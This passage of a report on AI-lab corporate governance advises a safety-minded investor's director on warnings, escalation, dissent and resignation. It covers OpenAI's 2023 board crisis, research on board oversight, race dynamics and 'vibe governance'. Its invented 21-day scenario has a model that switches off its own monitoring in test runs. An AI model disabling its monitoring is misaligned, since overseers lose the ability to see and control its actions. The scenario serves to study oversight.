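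An outsider could check most of this if the company published each year the number of safety reports, the median time to a full answer, how many reports missed the deadline, and how many led to a change. Karl Koch of AIWI calls publishing such statistics "Level 2 transparency". OpenAI had not committed to it when Transformer described the idea.

### Does this bypass managers and invite leaks?

Managers have reason to worry about a channel that takes staff warnings to the board. An engineer who lost an argument could reopen it with directors who understand the subject less well than her manager does. OpenAI argues that staff often resolve safety concerns best in normal discussions, because the details take a lot of context to understand. If managers think every disagreement may reach the board, they may also stop sharing doubts with their teams.

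Most concerns should still go to a manager first. An engineer who uses the channel has a right to an answer but no power over the decision, and the head of safety sees her report as soon as the chair does. The chair can send back complaints about product strategy or a colleague's manners. Senior executives can already take complaints to directors, as some at OpenAI did in 2023, and the channel gives junior staff the same chance.

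Fear of leaks is also reasonable, since an outside recipient adds one more place secrets could leak from. AI companies have lobbied against whistleblower provisions, arguing that they could expose trade secrets, according to The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*. The lab can limit the risk by keeping the evidence on its own systems and having the recipient read anything sensitive on site.

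An employee who wants to leak can do so without a channel to the board. Employees are most likely to go public when they believe nobody inside will listen, and the "Right to Warn" signatories were willing to try an adequate internal process first. Nobody has measured whether a channel to the board reduces leaks from AI labs. A board could run one for a year and compare the number of leaks before and after, but a single lab has too few leaks to prove much.

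## What should the director do when warnings are ignored?

Managers may ignore a warning even after it reaches the board intact. They may let the deadline for an answer pass, give an answer that the records contradict, or launch while the question is still open. The director then has nine options, which she should normally take in the order below. The early ones take little effort and produce documents that she would need for the later ones. If people could be hurt within days, she can take several at once.

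| Step | What triggers it | What it can achieve | What it risks | Who can take it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written question with a deadline | A vague or missing response to a serious warning | A signed answer that someone can check | Managers see her as hostile | One director |
| Formal motion | No adequate answer by the deadline | A decision that binds managers | A defeat looks like approval | One proposes, a majority decides |
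| Recorded dissent | A lost vote | A dated record for courts, regulators and later directors | Colleagues confide in her less | One director |
| Independent investigation | Accounts that conflict | Findings that don't depend on managers | A narrow scope clears everyone | A majority |
| Approach to other directors' appointers | A board that won't act | Pressure on directors, or new ones | A leak, or a charge of disloyalty | One director, within confidentiality rules |
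| Court action for records | A refusal to hand over documents | An order to produce them | Long delay and open conflict | One director |
| Report to a regulator or attorney general | Suspected lawbreaking | An inquiry with legal powers | No action in time | One director |
| Vote to remove the chief executive | Repeated deception, or defiance of the board | New leadership | Staff and investors force a reversal | A majority |
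| Resignation with reasons | No more truthful information or influence | Public attention | She loses her vote and her access | One director |

### What one director can do alone

One director can't delay a launch, but she can force a board meeting. Companies often get routine board approvals through written consents instead of meetings, but every director has to sign. If she declines, managers have to hold a meeting, where she can question them. The company's bylaws, its internal rules, determine who can call a special meeting. The director should check them in her first month, because some require two or more directors to make the request.

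The director's motion should name an action and a date, because a statement like "The board is concerned about the failure" commits nobody to anything. A motion that "the company will not release the model until an outside assessor has confirmed the fix" would force each director to choose. If nobody supports the motion, the minutes should still show that she proposed it.

After losing a vote, the director should hand in the text of her dissent before the meeting ends, because someone else usually drafts the minutes days or weeks later. Three sentences are enough to state what she voted against, which document worried her, and what would have changed her vote. In states that follow the Model Business Corporation Act, the law presumes that a director who attended a meeting agreed with its decisions unless she had her dissent or abstention recorded. Delaware applies a similar rule only to unlawful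 dividends and share buybacks, but a written dissent is still good evidence of what a director did.

A dissent also proves that she knew about the danger. If she never raises the matter again, a shareholder could use the dissent to argue that she consciously ignored a warning. She should therefore put a follow-up question on the next meeting's agenda.

A lone director can go to court to get company records, but she usually can't ask a judge to stop a launch. In *Schoon v. Smith* (2008), an investor's director at the chemical company Troy tried to sue other directors on the company's behalf. The Delaware Supreme Court held that he could not, because he owned no shares. The fund that appointed her could sue as a shareholder, but it would generally have to show why the board couldn't be trusted to decide whether to sue, and by then the model would have been public for months.

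### Whom she may tell

The director can discuss a warning with any other director, unless the board has openly set up a committee to handle it without her. She can also consult her own lawyer, but should share only the documents the question requires. Her confidentiality letter limits whom she can tell at her fund and what she can tell them.

The people who appoint other directors may not be entitled to the information directors receive. At Anthropic, for example, the Long-Term Benefit Trust is not part of the board. An investor's director there could ask the chair for permission to brief the trustees, or ask one of the Trust's four directors to brief them. If both refuse, she should get legal advice before going further. At a company whose founder controls the votes, she would have to raise the warnings with the founder, who has probably already made up his mind.

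Government officials are easier to approach. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. That doesn't cover a launch that is merely unwise, but a reckless launch may well breach the lab's own safety framework and so violate California's SB 53. California's attorney general enforces SB 53, which also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. At OpenAI, the attorneys general of Delaware and California could also act on a breach of the restructuring terms.

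SB 53's whistleblower protections don't cover outside directors, so the investor's director couldn't rely on them if her colleagues forced her off the board. No comparable rule protects her if she goes to the press. She would still have to keep the company's secrets if she resigned.

### Staying or resigning

A director who resigns from a listed US company can make her reasons public without leaking anything. The company must announce her departure within four business days. If an executive knows that she left over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, the announcement must describe the disagreement and include any letter she wrote about her resignation. A resignation letter about safety from Anthropic's investor director would become public even if managers objected, so she should leave out anything about weapons or security weaknesses. OpenAI doesn't have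 to make these disclosures while it remains private.

Publicity may not be enough. In September 2024, all seven independent directors of the genetic-testing company 23andMe resigned in a public letter after a dispute with its founder, Anne Wojcicki, over her plan to buy the company. Two of them were venture capitalists. Wojcicki, who controlled 49% of the votes, stayed as chief executive until the company filed for bankruptcy six months later.

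Resigning can even breach a director's duty. The independent directors of Puda Coal, which operated in China, suspected that its chairman had taken its main asset, and they resigned when he wouldn't cooperate. In 2013 Chancellor Leo Strine let a claim against them proceed. He doubted that directors who believed the asset had been stolen could simply quit without trying to recover it.

A director who stays keeps her vote, her access to records and the option of resigning later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she has a 5% chance of preventing a serious mistake at each of the next three launches, and that resigning has a 10% chance of changing the company's course. If she stays, her chance of preventing at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, which is better than her chance if she resigns. If managers start hiding information and her chance falls to 1% per launch, staying gives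 her only about a 3% chance, and she should leave.

Her presence also reassures outsiders. If the company cites its board's oversight when she knows that the board sees almost nothing, she is helping to mislead the public. She should write down in advance what would make her resign, such as a second false answer on a safety question, because it is easy to find reasons to give managers one more chance.

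### How OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members. Three ran the company: Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Toner, a policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that she had thought the nonprofit was "structured to resist pressure from investors", but that this depended on its leaders keeping the board informed.

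The directors who fired Sam Altman from OpenAI say he didn't keep them properly informed. In her first detailed account, in May 2024, Helen Toner said that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman hadn't told directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, according to NBC San Diego's *Former OpenAI board member explains why CEO Sam Altman was fired*. She also complained that he gave the board inaccurate safety information, and *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* describes one case. In late 2022, Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. He also didn't tell directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval.

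In October 2023 two executives told directors that they didn't trust Altman and showed them screenshots. Sutskever compiled a 52-page memo, which drew heavily on material from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. In a deposition in October 2025, he said he had sent the memo only to the three outside directors, by disappearing email. He feared that if Altman learned of their discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear".

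The three outside directors and Sutskever signed a document on November 16 that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive, according to The Verge Today (2026). They told the public the next day that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. According to an internal memo, the decision was not a response to malfeasance. Emmett Shear, who replaced Murati two days later, wrote that the board had not acted over any specific disagreement on safety, according to *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*. These statements told staff almost nothing about why the board had dismissed Altman.

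The dismissal also put at risk a deal in which employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. On Sunday, November 19, Murati texted Altman that the directors were "convinced about their decision". Her complaints had helped persuade them to dismiss him, but she was now trying to reverse the decision and hoped that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, could help. That night, Altman suggested that she and her colleagues organise a petition of people threatening to quit, according to messages in Internal Tech Emails' *Directionally very bad*. An earlier text suggests that staff already had a letter in mind. About 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed such a letter, including Sutskever, who said that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

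Microsoft's offer to hire them all made the threat believable. Toner testified in May 2026 that it "changed the calculus for us", according to California Insider. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Nadella acknowledged offering to pay up to $29 billion to bring over Altman and others, but denied demanding Altman's return. He also acknowledged internal messages in which he approved some proposed directors and rejected others.

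Sutskever testified that the directors also briefly considered a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have run OpenAI, but practical obstacles prevented it. By the night of November 21 they had agreed to bring Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and was joined by two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers.

Taylor and Summers oversaw a review by the law firm WilmerHale. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024, but not the report. The firm found "a significant breakdown of trust" between the old board and Altman and Brockman, according to Newsio (2024). By OpenAI's account, the firm also found that the directors were entitled to dismiss Altman but that his conduct did not require it, and the firm said they acted quickly, without a full inquiry, without warning important stakeholders and without hearing his answer. Altman rejoined the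 board the same month.

### What the evidence shows

Sworn testimony in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI supports much of what the directors said. Toner repeated under oath that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Murati's evidence matters most because she was describing her own conversation with Altman. She testified that he had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip an internal safety review. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no", Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury*.

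Sutskever's memo is weaker evidence because, as he conceded, he had not checked many of its claims with the people they concerned. He said that it hadn't occurred to him to do so, that he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge, and that the board's process had been rushed.

People still disagree about Altman's intentions. He testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He has described ChatGPT as a low-key research preview, built on a model that had been available for months, and has said that he didn't benefit from the startup fund. Both explanations could be true, but a board that oversees safety should still have heard about a public launch beforehand.

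The directors' motives are also in dispute. Two days after the dismissal, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to colleagues that Sutskever had been increasingly at odds with Altman, according to Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026). Sutskever testified that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year. But personal conflict doesn't explain why three outside directors agreed with him, and Toner and McCauley still defended the decision in 2024. The popular theory that a breakthrough known as Q* influenced the board is probably wrong. Toner called reports of this "totally false", according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*.

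### Lessons for a difficult vote

A director preparing to challenge a chief executive should build her case on a few events she can prove. Three false statements, each with a date, the original document and a firsthand witness, would be more useful than 52 pages of screenshots. She should also get the chief executive's answer before the board votes. If she fears he will destroy evidence or pressure witnesses, the company's lawyers or an outside firm can secure the records first.

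She should find out how firm her allies' support is. With Altman and Brockman gone, the three outside directors still outnumbered Sutskever after he changed sides, so they could legally have held out. They gave way because they risked being left with a company without staff. Before a vote like this, each supporter should say in writing what they will do if most of the staff threaten to leave. The proposed interim chief executive should do the same and agree to defend the decision publicly.

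Directors who plan such a vote need their own lawyer. A company lawyer told OpenAI's directors that they could be breaching their duties if the company fell apart, which Toner regarded as intimidation, according to *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023). The claim was at least doubtful, because the directors owed their duty to a nonprofit mission. An independent lawyer could have prepared a reply before the vote.

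The director should also have a public explanation ready. If the directors could prove the GPT-4 incident, they could have announced that Altman had told them a safety committee had approved three features when it had approved only one. They may have kept quiet to protect the executives who had complained. But Altman's supporters spoke freely all weekend, and many employees had to decide whether to sign the letter without hearing the case against him.

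Finally, directors should expect investors to defend the value of their shares. Some of OpenAI's investors looked into suing the board. A director should assume that a large investor will offer the departing chief executive money, computing power or a job within days. Before the vote, the board should find out how long the company could operate without new funding and which contracts a partner could cancel.

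Nvidia's board went through something similar in November 2026, over conduct rather than AI safety. On November 11, the directors accepted the resignation of Jensen Huang, the company's co-founder and chief executive, after press reports about his personal relationships. An open letter supporting him drew more than 200,000 signatures, and President Trump intervened. On November 17, the interim chief executive said the board would not reinstate Huang. Five days later, it voted unanimously to do so, according to Observer's *Why Nvidia’s Board Reversed Course and Brought Jensen Huang Back as CEO* (2026).

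Nvidia's directors said they were satisfied Huang had been candid and that officials had convinced them he posed no security risk. They may have been right to change their minds, but a governance expert quoted in CBS News' *Huang's return as Nvidia CEO raises questions about its board, experts said* (2026) saw a "lack of courage". Either way, a board that isn't prepared to defend a removal for at least two weeks should choose a smaller step, such as delaying one release.

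### Twenty-one days before a launch

Suppose a listed Delaware lab has seven directors: two executives, four outsiders and one investor's director. Its safety committee can advise but can't block a release. On day 21 the lab plans to launch a model that carries out long tasks by itself.

On day 0, the safety lead reports that the model switched off its own monitoring in 6 of 400 test runs. Engineers tried to fix this, but the model did it again in 2 of 400 new runs. She wants another month. Managers propose to launch on time and finish the fix afterwards.

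Managers can truthfully say that failures fell by two-thirds, but this could be luck. If the fix did nothing, each of the eight failures was equally likely to fall in either batch. The chance of two or fewer in the second batch would then be

(1 + 8 + 28)/2⁸ ≈ 14%.

Two failures in 400 runs are also consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate as high as about 1.6%. At that rate, if customers started 100,000 such tasks a day, around 1,600 would run unmonitored.

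| Day | What the investor's director does | Where it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Speaks to the safety lead alone and writes down what failed and what would settle the question. Tells her fund to stop trading the lab's shares. | The safety lead fears for her job and plays the problem down. |
| 1 | Asks the chief executive in writing who accepted the failure rate, whether the safety framework allows it, and what would stop the launch. Copies the chair and general counsel. Sets day 4 as the deadline. | He offers a phone call instead. She emails him her notes of the call and asks him to correct them. |
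| 4 | Receives an answer that calls the risk "low" and includes no logs. Asks to read the logs at the lab by day 6. | The company stalls, and no court is likely to rule before day 21. |
| 6 | Reads the logs of all eight failures with an engineer who didn't work on the fix. Writes a one-page summary. | She misunderstands the evidence and loses credibility. |
| 7 to 9 | Calls the four outside directors one by one and sends them the page. She needs three of them for a majority. | The chief executive reaches them first. |
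| 10 | Calls a special meeting with another director's support and circulates her motions. | The bylaws require more directors to ask. |
| 12 | Moves to delay the launch and loses 4–3. Moves that an outside assessor test the fix by day 18, and wins 5–2. Records her dissent on the first vote. | The board rejects both motions. |
| 14 | Reads the draft safety summary that the lab will publish. It omits the failures, so she tells the general counsel in writing that it could mislead the public. | The lawyers add a vague sentence. |
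| 18 | Receives the assessor's full report: 15 failures in 3,000 runs, or 0.5%. | The assessor runs out of time. |
| 19 | Proposes two options to the board: wait 30 days, or launch on time without the long tasks. | The board accepts the risk to keep the date. |
| 20 | If the board has voted to launch unchanged, files a second dissent. If she suspects that the launch breaks the law, reports it to California's attorney general, on her own lawyer's advice. | The state can't act in a day. |
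| 21 | Asks for a daily count of failures and a level at which managers will switch off the long tasks. | Managers agree to a level and then ignore it. |

The attempt is most likely to fail between days 7 and 9, because directors who have publicly supported a launch date are reluctant to change it. The investor's director should ask each of them which result would change their mind, then base the assessor's test on their answers. A director who said on day 8 that ten failures in 3,000 runs would worry him will find it harder to dismiss fifteen.

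She splits her request into two motions on day 12 because a test costs little, and some directors who won't delay a launch will still pay to learn more. The limited launch on day 19 is probably the best result she can get. It gives managers most of the revenue and publicity they wanted but excludes the tasks the model failed.

The safety lead takes a bigger personal risk than the director. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in 2026. The employees say the company punished them for speaking out, while the company says they mishandled sensitive information. The director should therefore ask the board's chair on day 1 to require the safety committee's agreement before anyone dismisses or reassigns the safety lead.

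The fund may also tell its director to stop. If the fund has a contractual right to the seat, it can often replace her, perhaps before day 19. She should remind her partners that she owes her duty to the company, and make sure another director has her one-page summary.

If the model launches unchanged, the director should stay on past day 21, because the failure counts will arrive soon after and only directors can demand to see them. She should set a later date, such as day 51, to decide whether to resign. If managers have withheld the counts or ignored the agreed limit by then, she has a strong reason to resign and can give the specifics in her resignation letter.

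## Does oversight by boards and investors make companies safer?

Nobody has measured whether boards or investors make AI labs safer, so a director could follow the whole 21-day plan, win the limited launch, and still not know whether she had prevented any harm. Researchers who studied similar questions at factories, nursing homes, banks and young technology companies found that investors do change companies, but the evidence that safety improves is strongest where investors also profit from the improvement.

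### Does an investor's attention change a company?

An investor may visit a company often because it is already doing well, so comparing companies that get many visits with those that get few does little to show whether visits help. Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend's *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring* avoids this problem by studying new airline routes. In 1988, for example, Delta opened a direct flight between Boston and Salt Lake City. This made it easier for Flagship Ventures, a venture firm near Boston, to visit Anesta, a drug company in Salt Lake City that it had backed. Delta is unlikely to have opened the route because of one small company. If Anesta then improved more than companies whose investors got no new flight, closer contact probably helped.

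The sample covered 22,986 American companies between 1977 and 2006. New airline routes cut the round trip between investor and company by about two hours on average for 1,131 pairs. The companies then produced 3.1% more patents, and other inventors cited each patent 5.8% more often. Their chance of going public in a given year rose by about one percentage point. These effects came mainly from lead investors, who usually do most of the monitoring, and most of them appeared one to two years after the route opened. Bernstein and his colleagues also compared companies within the same city, to rule out a local boom as the cause of both the new flights and the extra patents.

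Attention from investors therefore seems to have a real effect. But the study measured patents and stock listings, which investors want anyway, and didn't measure safety. At an AI lab, a more involved investor might just help the company release its next model sooner. Weaker evidence suggests that attention also affects safety. Zhang (2025), a doctoral thesis, links distracted shareholders to higher rates of workplace injury, especially at companies with weak governance.

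### Workplace injuries and nursing-home deaths

In *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020) studied whether workplace injuries rose or fell after investment funds bought whole companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money. They followed workplaces of listed US companies bought between 1997 and 2007, from four years before each purchase to four years after, and compared each workplace with up to five others of similar size in the same industry.

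Before the buyouts, these workplaces had about 6.7 injuries a year per 100 employees. Afterwards the rate fell by 0.74 to 1.00 relative to the comparison group, a drop of 11% to 15%. At least part of the improvement was probably real and not just underreporting, because government inspectors on unannounced visits also became 22% to 29% less likely to find a serious violation.

Cohn and his colleagues found no link between the fall in injuries and new directors, a new chair, or fund executives joining the board. The executives they interviewed instead described owners who collected and monitored much more information, sometimes including safety records. This suggests that a director will achieve more by getting regular, detailed reports than by just holding the seat. A fund that owns the whole company can order such reports, but Spark owns less than 1% of Anthropic and has to persuade others.

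Buyouts had the opposite effect in nursing homes. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) studied 1,674 US homes that private equity funds bought in 128 deals between 2000 and 2017. Its data covered 4.2 million short-stay patients on Medicare, the government insurance programme for older people. It counted deaths during the stay and in the 90 days after it.

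Gupta and colleagues estimated that going to a fund-owned home raised a patient's chance of dying by 11%. A simple comparison showed deaths rising by only about 2% after a buyout, but it hid some of the harm because the homes had also begun to admit healthier patients. To correct for this, the researchers used the fact that patients tend to choose a home near where they live. Distance strongly predicts which home a patient enters but showed no link to how ill the patient was on the available measures. After a buyout, nursing assistants' hours per patient fell by 3%, and the homes' interest payments more than tripled.

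The 11% is an average, and some patients did slightly better in fund-owned homes. Gupta and colleagues also can't fully separate the effect of fund ownership from the kind of homes the funds chose to buy. But they checked that deaths weren't already rising before the buyouts, and their sample is far larger than those of earlier studies, some of which found little change in quality.

The most likely reason for the difference is that harming workers costs a company more money than harming nursing-home patients does. Injuries to workers lead to lost time, fines and sometimes lawsuits for the employer. Cohn and his colleagues found that the companies whose injury rates fell most were also more likely to go public later, which is usually the most profitable way for a fund to sell. Nursing-home patients are often too frail to judge their care or move elsewhere, and the government provides about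 75% of the average home's revenue, so a home can cut staff without losing much money.

If an AI lab caused a catastrophe, most of the people harmed would be outsiders who have no contract with the lab and no say in its decisions. This makes a lab more like a nursing home than a factory. Smaller incidents do cost the lab money, because an attack like the one on Hugging Face can lead to paused training, lawsuits and lost customers. The director can therefore expect her fund to support her efforts to prevent embarrassing failures that happen every year, but she can't count on its support for preventing a disaster that will probably never happen while it owns the shares.

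### Independent directors and risk committees

Guo and Wang (2024), in *How Board Independence Can Affect Employee Safety and Health*, studied stock-exchange rules that took effect in 2003 and forced some companies to appoint more independent directors. The rules applied to 88 of the 377 parent companies in their sample, according to Safety+Health's *Independence on corporate boards benefits worker safety, researchers say*. Workplace safety improved at the companies that had to change their boards. Those companies also spent more on safety and more often tied the chief executive's pay to it.

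But other researchers who studied the same wave of reforms found that injuries rose at companies that moved to an independent board, and that those companies became less likely to tie pay to safety. Perhaps outside directors resist dangerous cuts at some companies and push for quick profits at others. Until someone explains the conflicting findings, a director shouldn't assume that independence alone makes a board careful.

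Studies of risk committees, the nearest common equivalent of a board safety committee, are discouraging. *The Influence of Board of Directors' Risk Oversight on Risk Management Maturity* (2015) reports no significant link between having a dedicated risk committee and well-developed risk management. Hines and Peters (2015), in *Voluntary risk management committee formation*, found no consistent improvement in risk or profit after companies set up risk committees, and concluded that they looked more symbolic than substantive. Banks with a risk committee did no better in the 2008 financial crisis than banks without one.

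These were mostly ordinary committees dealing with financial risk, and few would have had the staff or blocking powers in the model charter described earlier. They show that creating a committee isn't enough. The 2015 study of risk oversight found the strongest effects where both the whole board and at least one committee were responsible for risk. These effects came through better risk management inside the company. A lab's full board should therefore keep safety on its own agenda even after it sets up a committee.

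Nobody knows much about what a board has to do to prevent accidents. Ebbevi, Von Thiele Schwarz and Hasson reviewed the research on boards and workplace health and safety, and found "a total lack of research on the basic mechanics". This report's recommendations for a director therefore rest mostly on court cases, accident inquiries and reasoning about incentives.

### Why ten safe years would prove little

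Cohn and his colleagues could detect an 11% change because workplace injuries happen all the time. AI catastrophes are much rarer, and a lab could go many years without one by luck. Suppose that five labs each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and that strong boards would halve it. Over ten years, the chance that no catastrophe happens is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61% if strong boards make no difference, and 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 78% if they halve the risk.

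Someone who gave even odds to these two possibilities, and then saw all five labs with strong boards go ten years without a catastrophe, should be only 56% confident that the boards helped. The ten years would be even weaker evidence if the labs' risks were linked, for example because they all used the same faulty safeguard.

A board should therefore judge its work by events that are common enough to count. These include blocked attempts at misbehaviour, safeguards that outside testers defeat, and hours in which monitoring fails. Nobody has shown how well such events predict a catastrophe, and a lab can lower the counts by looking less hard. A board can still learn much more from them than from waiting for a disaster.

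### Would a cautious lab only hand the lead to a rival?

A chief executive who wants to launch can tell the board that a delay won't keep a dangerous model out of the world, because a less careful competitor will build it first. This argument is serious because it means a director's caution could make things worse. But it holds only if such a competitor would in fact build the model first, and managers should be able to defend that claim.

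Let *p* be the chance that this lab is the first to build a system capable of causing a catastrophe. Let *a* be the risk of catastrophe if it is first, and *b* the risk if a rival is. Suppose a safety measure reduces *a* by *d* but costs time, which reduces *p* by *s*. The measure increases the total risk only if

*s* × (*b* − *a*) > (*p* − *s*) × *d*.

The left side is the harm from giving a more dangerous rival a better chance of winning. The right side is the benefit of being safer if the lab still wins. As an invented example, suppose *p* is 40%, *a* is 10% and *b* is 20%, and the measure cuts the lab's own risk by two percentage points. If the delay lowers *p* by five points, the total risk falls from 16% to 15.8%. If it lowers *p* by ten points, the total risk rises to 16.4%. The measure breaks even when *p* falls by about 6.7 points.

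Most of what a safety-minded director would ask for would barely slow the lab. Reading logs, questioning the head of safety in private and hearing staff warnings all leave *s* close to zero, so the objection doesn't apply to them. Short pauses may not slow the lab much either. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August 2026 and still began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September.

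The objection also holds only if the rival is more dangerous. Every lab can claim this about its competitors, but they can't all be right. When managers raise the objection, the director should ask which rival they mean, how many weeks ahead it would get, and what evidence they have that it is less careful. She should also ask how they know the rival wouldn't slow down too, since a company under less competitive pressure may spend longer on its own tests.

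The objection is strongest against a long pause by one lab in a close race. Anthropic accepted much of this objection when it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei called for the industry to coordinate its pace. Altman agreed that labs needed to do this, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right", but Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

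If competitors slow down together, *s* is close to zero and even a long delay can reduce the total risk. A chief executive who has called for a joint slowdown has accepted that the present pace is too dangerous, and will find it hard to tell the board that the lab's own schedule is safe. But calling for coordination doesn't commit the lab to anything, and a lab that slows down alone still faces the original problem.

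The director could test how serious the calls for a coordinated slowdown are by proposing a conditional resolution, which might read, "The company will delay its next frontier training run by up to 90 days if at least two named competitors accept the same delay and outside assessors confirm that they are keeping to it." The lab would give up nothing if its competitors refused. Managers who publicly favour a slowdown but oppose even this resolution should explain why. The company's lawyers would have to check the wording first, because competitors who agree to delay their products may break competition law. A government could solve that problem by organising the agreement itself.

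### Is this a job for governments?

Roberto Tallarita, a professor at Harvard Law School, thinks that corporate governance can't handle catastrophic risk from AI. In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), written after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated Altman, he argues that if a company limits its pursuit of profit, those limits will erode. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call this "amoral drift". *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 article in the *Harvard Law Review*, suggests that OpenAI may already have drifted far from its original commitments.

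Even a perfectly written restraint on pursuing profit might fail, because investors and staff can go elsewhere. Matteo Gatti, who reviewed Tallarita's article for Jotwell, explains that a lab that truly ruled out pursuing profit would attract less capital than one that left the matter vague. A competitor could also hire the lab's staff, as Microsoft offered to do with OpenAI's in 2023. Anthropic has raised huge sums despite its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is some evidence against this. But investors may have accepted the Trust because they didn't expect it to cost them much.

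Tallarita also points out that no contract can cover everything, so corporate law gives someone, usually the board, the right to decide when something unexpected happens. That right is useless, he argues, if the unexpected event is an AI system that nobody can switch off. He therefore wants governments to impose legal controls like those on nuclear materials and biological hazards.

*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) goes further and warns that directors who put the mission first can undermine it. At OpenAI, Altman stayed while the directors most concerned about safety left. Fried told Fortune (2026) that "overall safety has been harmed by the guardians' attempt to increase safety". His claim is hard to establish because nobody knows how OpenAI would have behaved if the directors had done nothing. The company has since gained a safety committee that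 can halt a release, though two attorneys general had to insist on some of its protections.

Tallarita is right that a board can't replace a government. Only a government can bind every lab at once, which also deals with the rival-lab problem, and only a government can make a lab pay for harm to outsiders. Having to pay would give investors in AI companies a reason to prevent that harm, much as factory owners have a reason to prevent injuries. Tallarita hopes for something similar when he says the best chance for private governance is to make safety profitable.

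But Tallarita's argument about switching off an AI system applies to governments too. Neither a regulator nor a director can turn off an uncontrollable system. Both have to act before the system is built or widely used, and for now a lab's directors can see the test results earlier than almost any official. Tallarita accepts that "good corporate governance can help in the transitional phase", according to Board Agenda. American law currently leaves most decisions about upcoming models to the companies that build them.

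Good boards can also make regulation work better. California's SB 53 largely holds companies to safety frameworks that they write themselves, so a director who strengthens her company's framework also strengthens what the state can enforce. A diligent board's records would also help an inspector or a court. Strine (2025), an article on the corporate use of AI by a former chief justice of Delaware, discusses both external regulation and changes inside companies.

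The director should also look at how her company tries to influence the law. She could ask for a quarterly list of every bill on AI safety that the company or its trade groups supported, opposed or tried to amend, with the reasons. An outsider could compare the company's public statements with its lobbying disclosures. If managers tell lawmakers that strong internal oversight makes a law unnecessary, the director should make sure the oversight they describe exists.

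### Telling oversight from display

A thoughtful director with a good reputation is useful to a lab even if she changes nothing. Her presence may reassure customers, recruits and lawmakers, who might otherwise demand more of the lab. She could make a dangerous project more dangerous by helping it grow faster. Hines and Peters' results suggest that companies sometimes form committees for appearances.

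In *Boards Need to Step Up on AI*, the company director Nora Denzel describes the problem of "vibe governance", in which a company has a policy, a framework and staff training that sound reassuring, but nobody can show that its controls work.

A director's questions justify her staying on the board only if they change what the company does. Her replacement would often ask fewer questions, but almost anyone in any job could use a similar argument to excuse staying. To find out whether her questions change anything, she and outsiders should look for results that would be hard for a company to fake.

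| Sign of real oversight | What should be on record | How managers could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| The board changed a decision | The managers' original request, the change that directors demanded, and proof that staff carried it out | They ask for more than they want, then give way |
| The board delayed a release | The planned date, set before the committee met, and the test or repair that the delay made possible | They set an early date that they never expected to meet |
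| The company published a finding that managers wanted to withhold | The assessor's account of what managers asked to remove | They object to something trivial |
| Money moved | Computing power that safety teams used before and after the board's vote | They relabel product work as safety research |
| Bad news reached the board early | The dates when staff found a problem, directors heard of it, and the public learned of it | They report many small faults and hold back a large one |

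The director should judge these signs together, because a careful lab might go a year without needing a delay. Refusals alone are also a poor measure, since managers who expect hard questions may fix problems before they submit a request, which leaves the committee less to change. Comparing early drafts of risk papers with the final versions would show some of this influence.

A long run of unchanged approvals should still cause concern. Suppose a careful committee would change at least one in ten requests and decides on 12 a year. It would have at most about a 28% chance of changing nothing in the first year (0.9¹²) and about a 2% chance over three years (0.9³⁶). If a committee has changed nothing after three years, either the managers' requests are unusually good or the committee isn't checking them properly. An outside assessor could read five of the 36 requests, chosen at random, to find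 out which.

Outsiders now have very little of this information. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that the company could hold back a model, but no public evidence shows that a director caused the cancellation or would have insisted on it. The risk reports and assessors' summaries that labs publish mostly describe models and safeguards, not what the board changed.

An investor's director can make it harder for the company to use her just to look safe. The model charter requires a yearly count of the safety committee's decisions. Before she joins, she could ask the company to agree in writing not to cite her or the committee as evidence of safety unless it also publishes that count. She should also keep a list of decisions that changed because of something she asked, with a document that proves each change. If the list is still empty after a year, she should tell the chair that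 the company can no longer use her name to reassure anyone.
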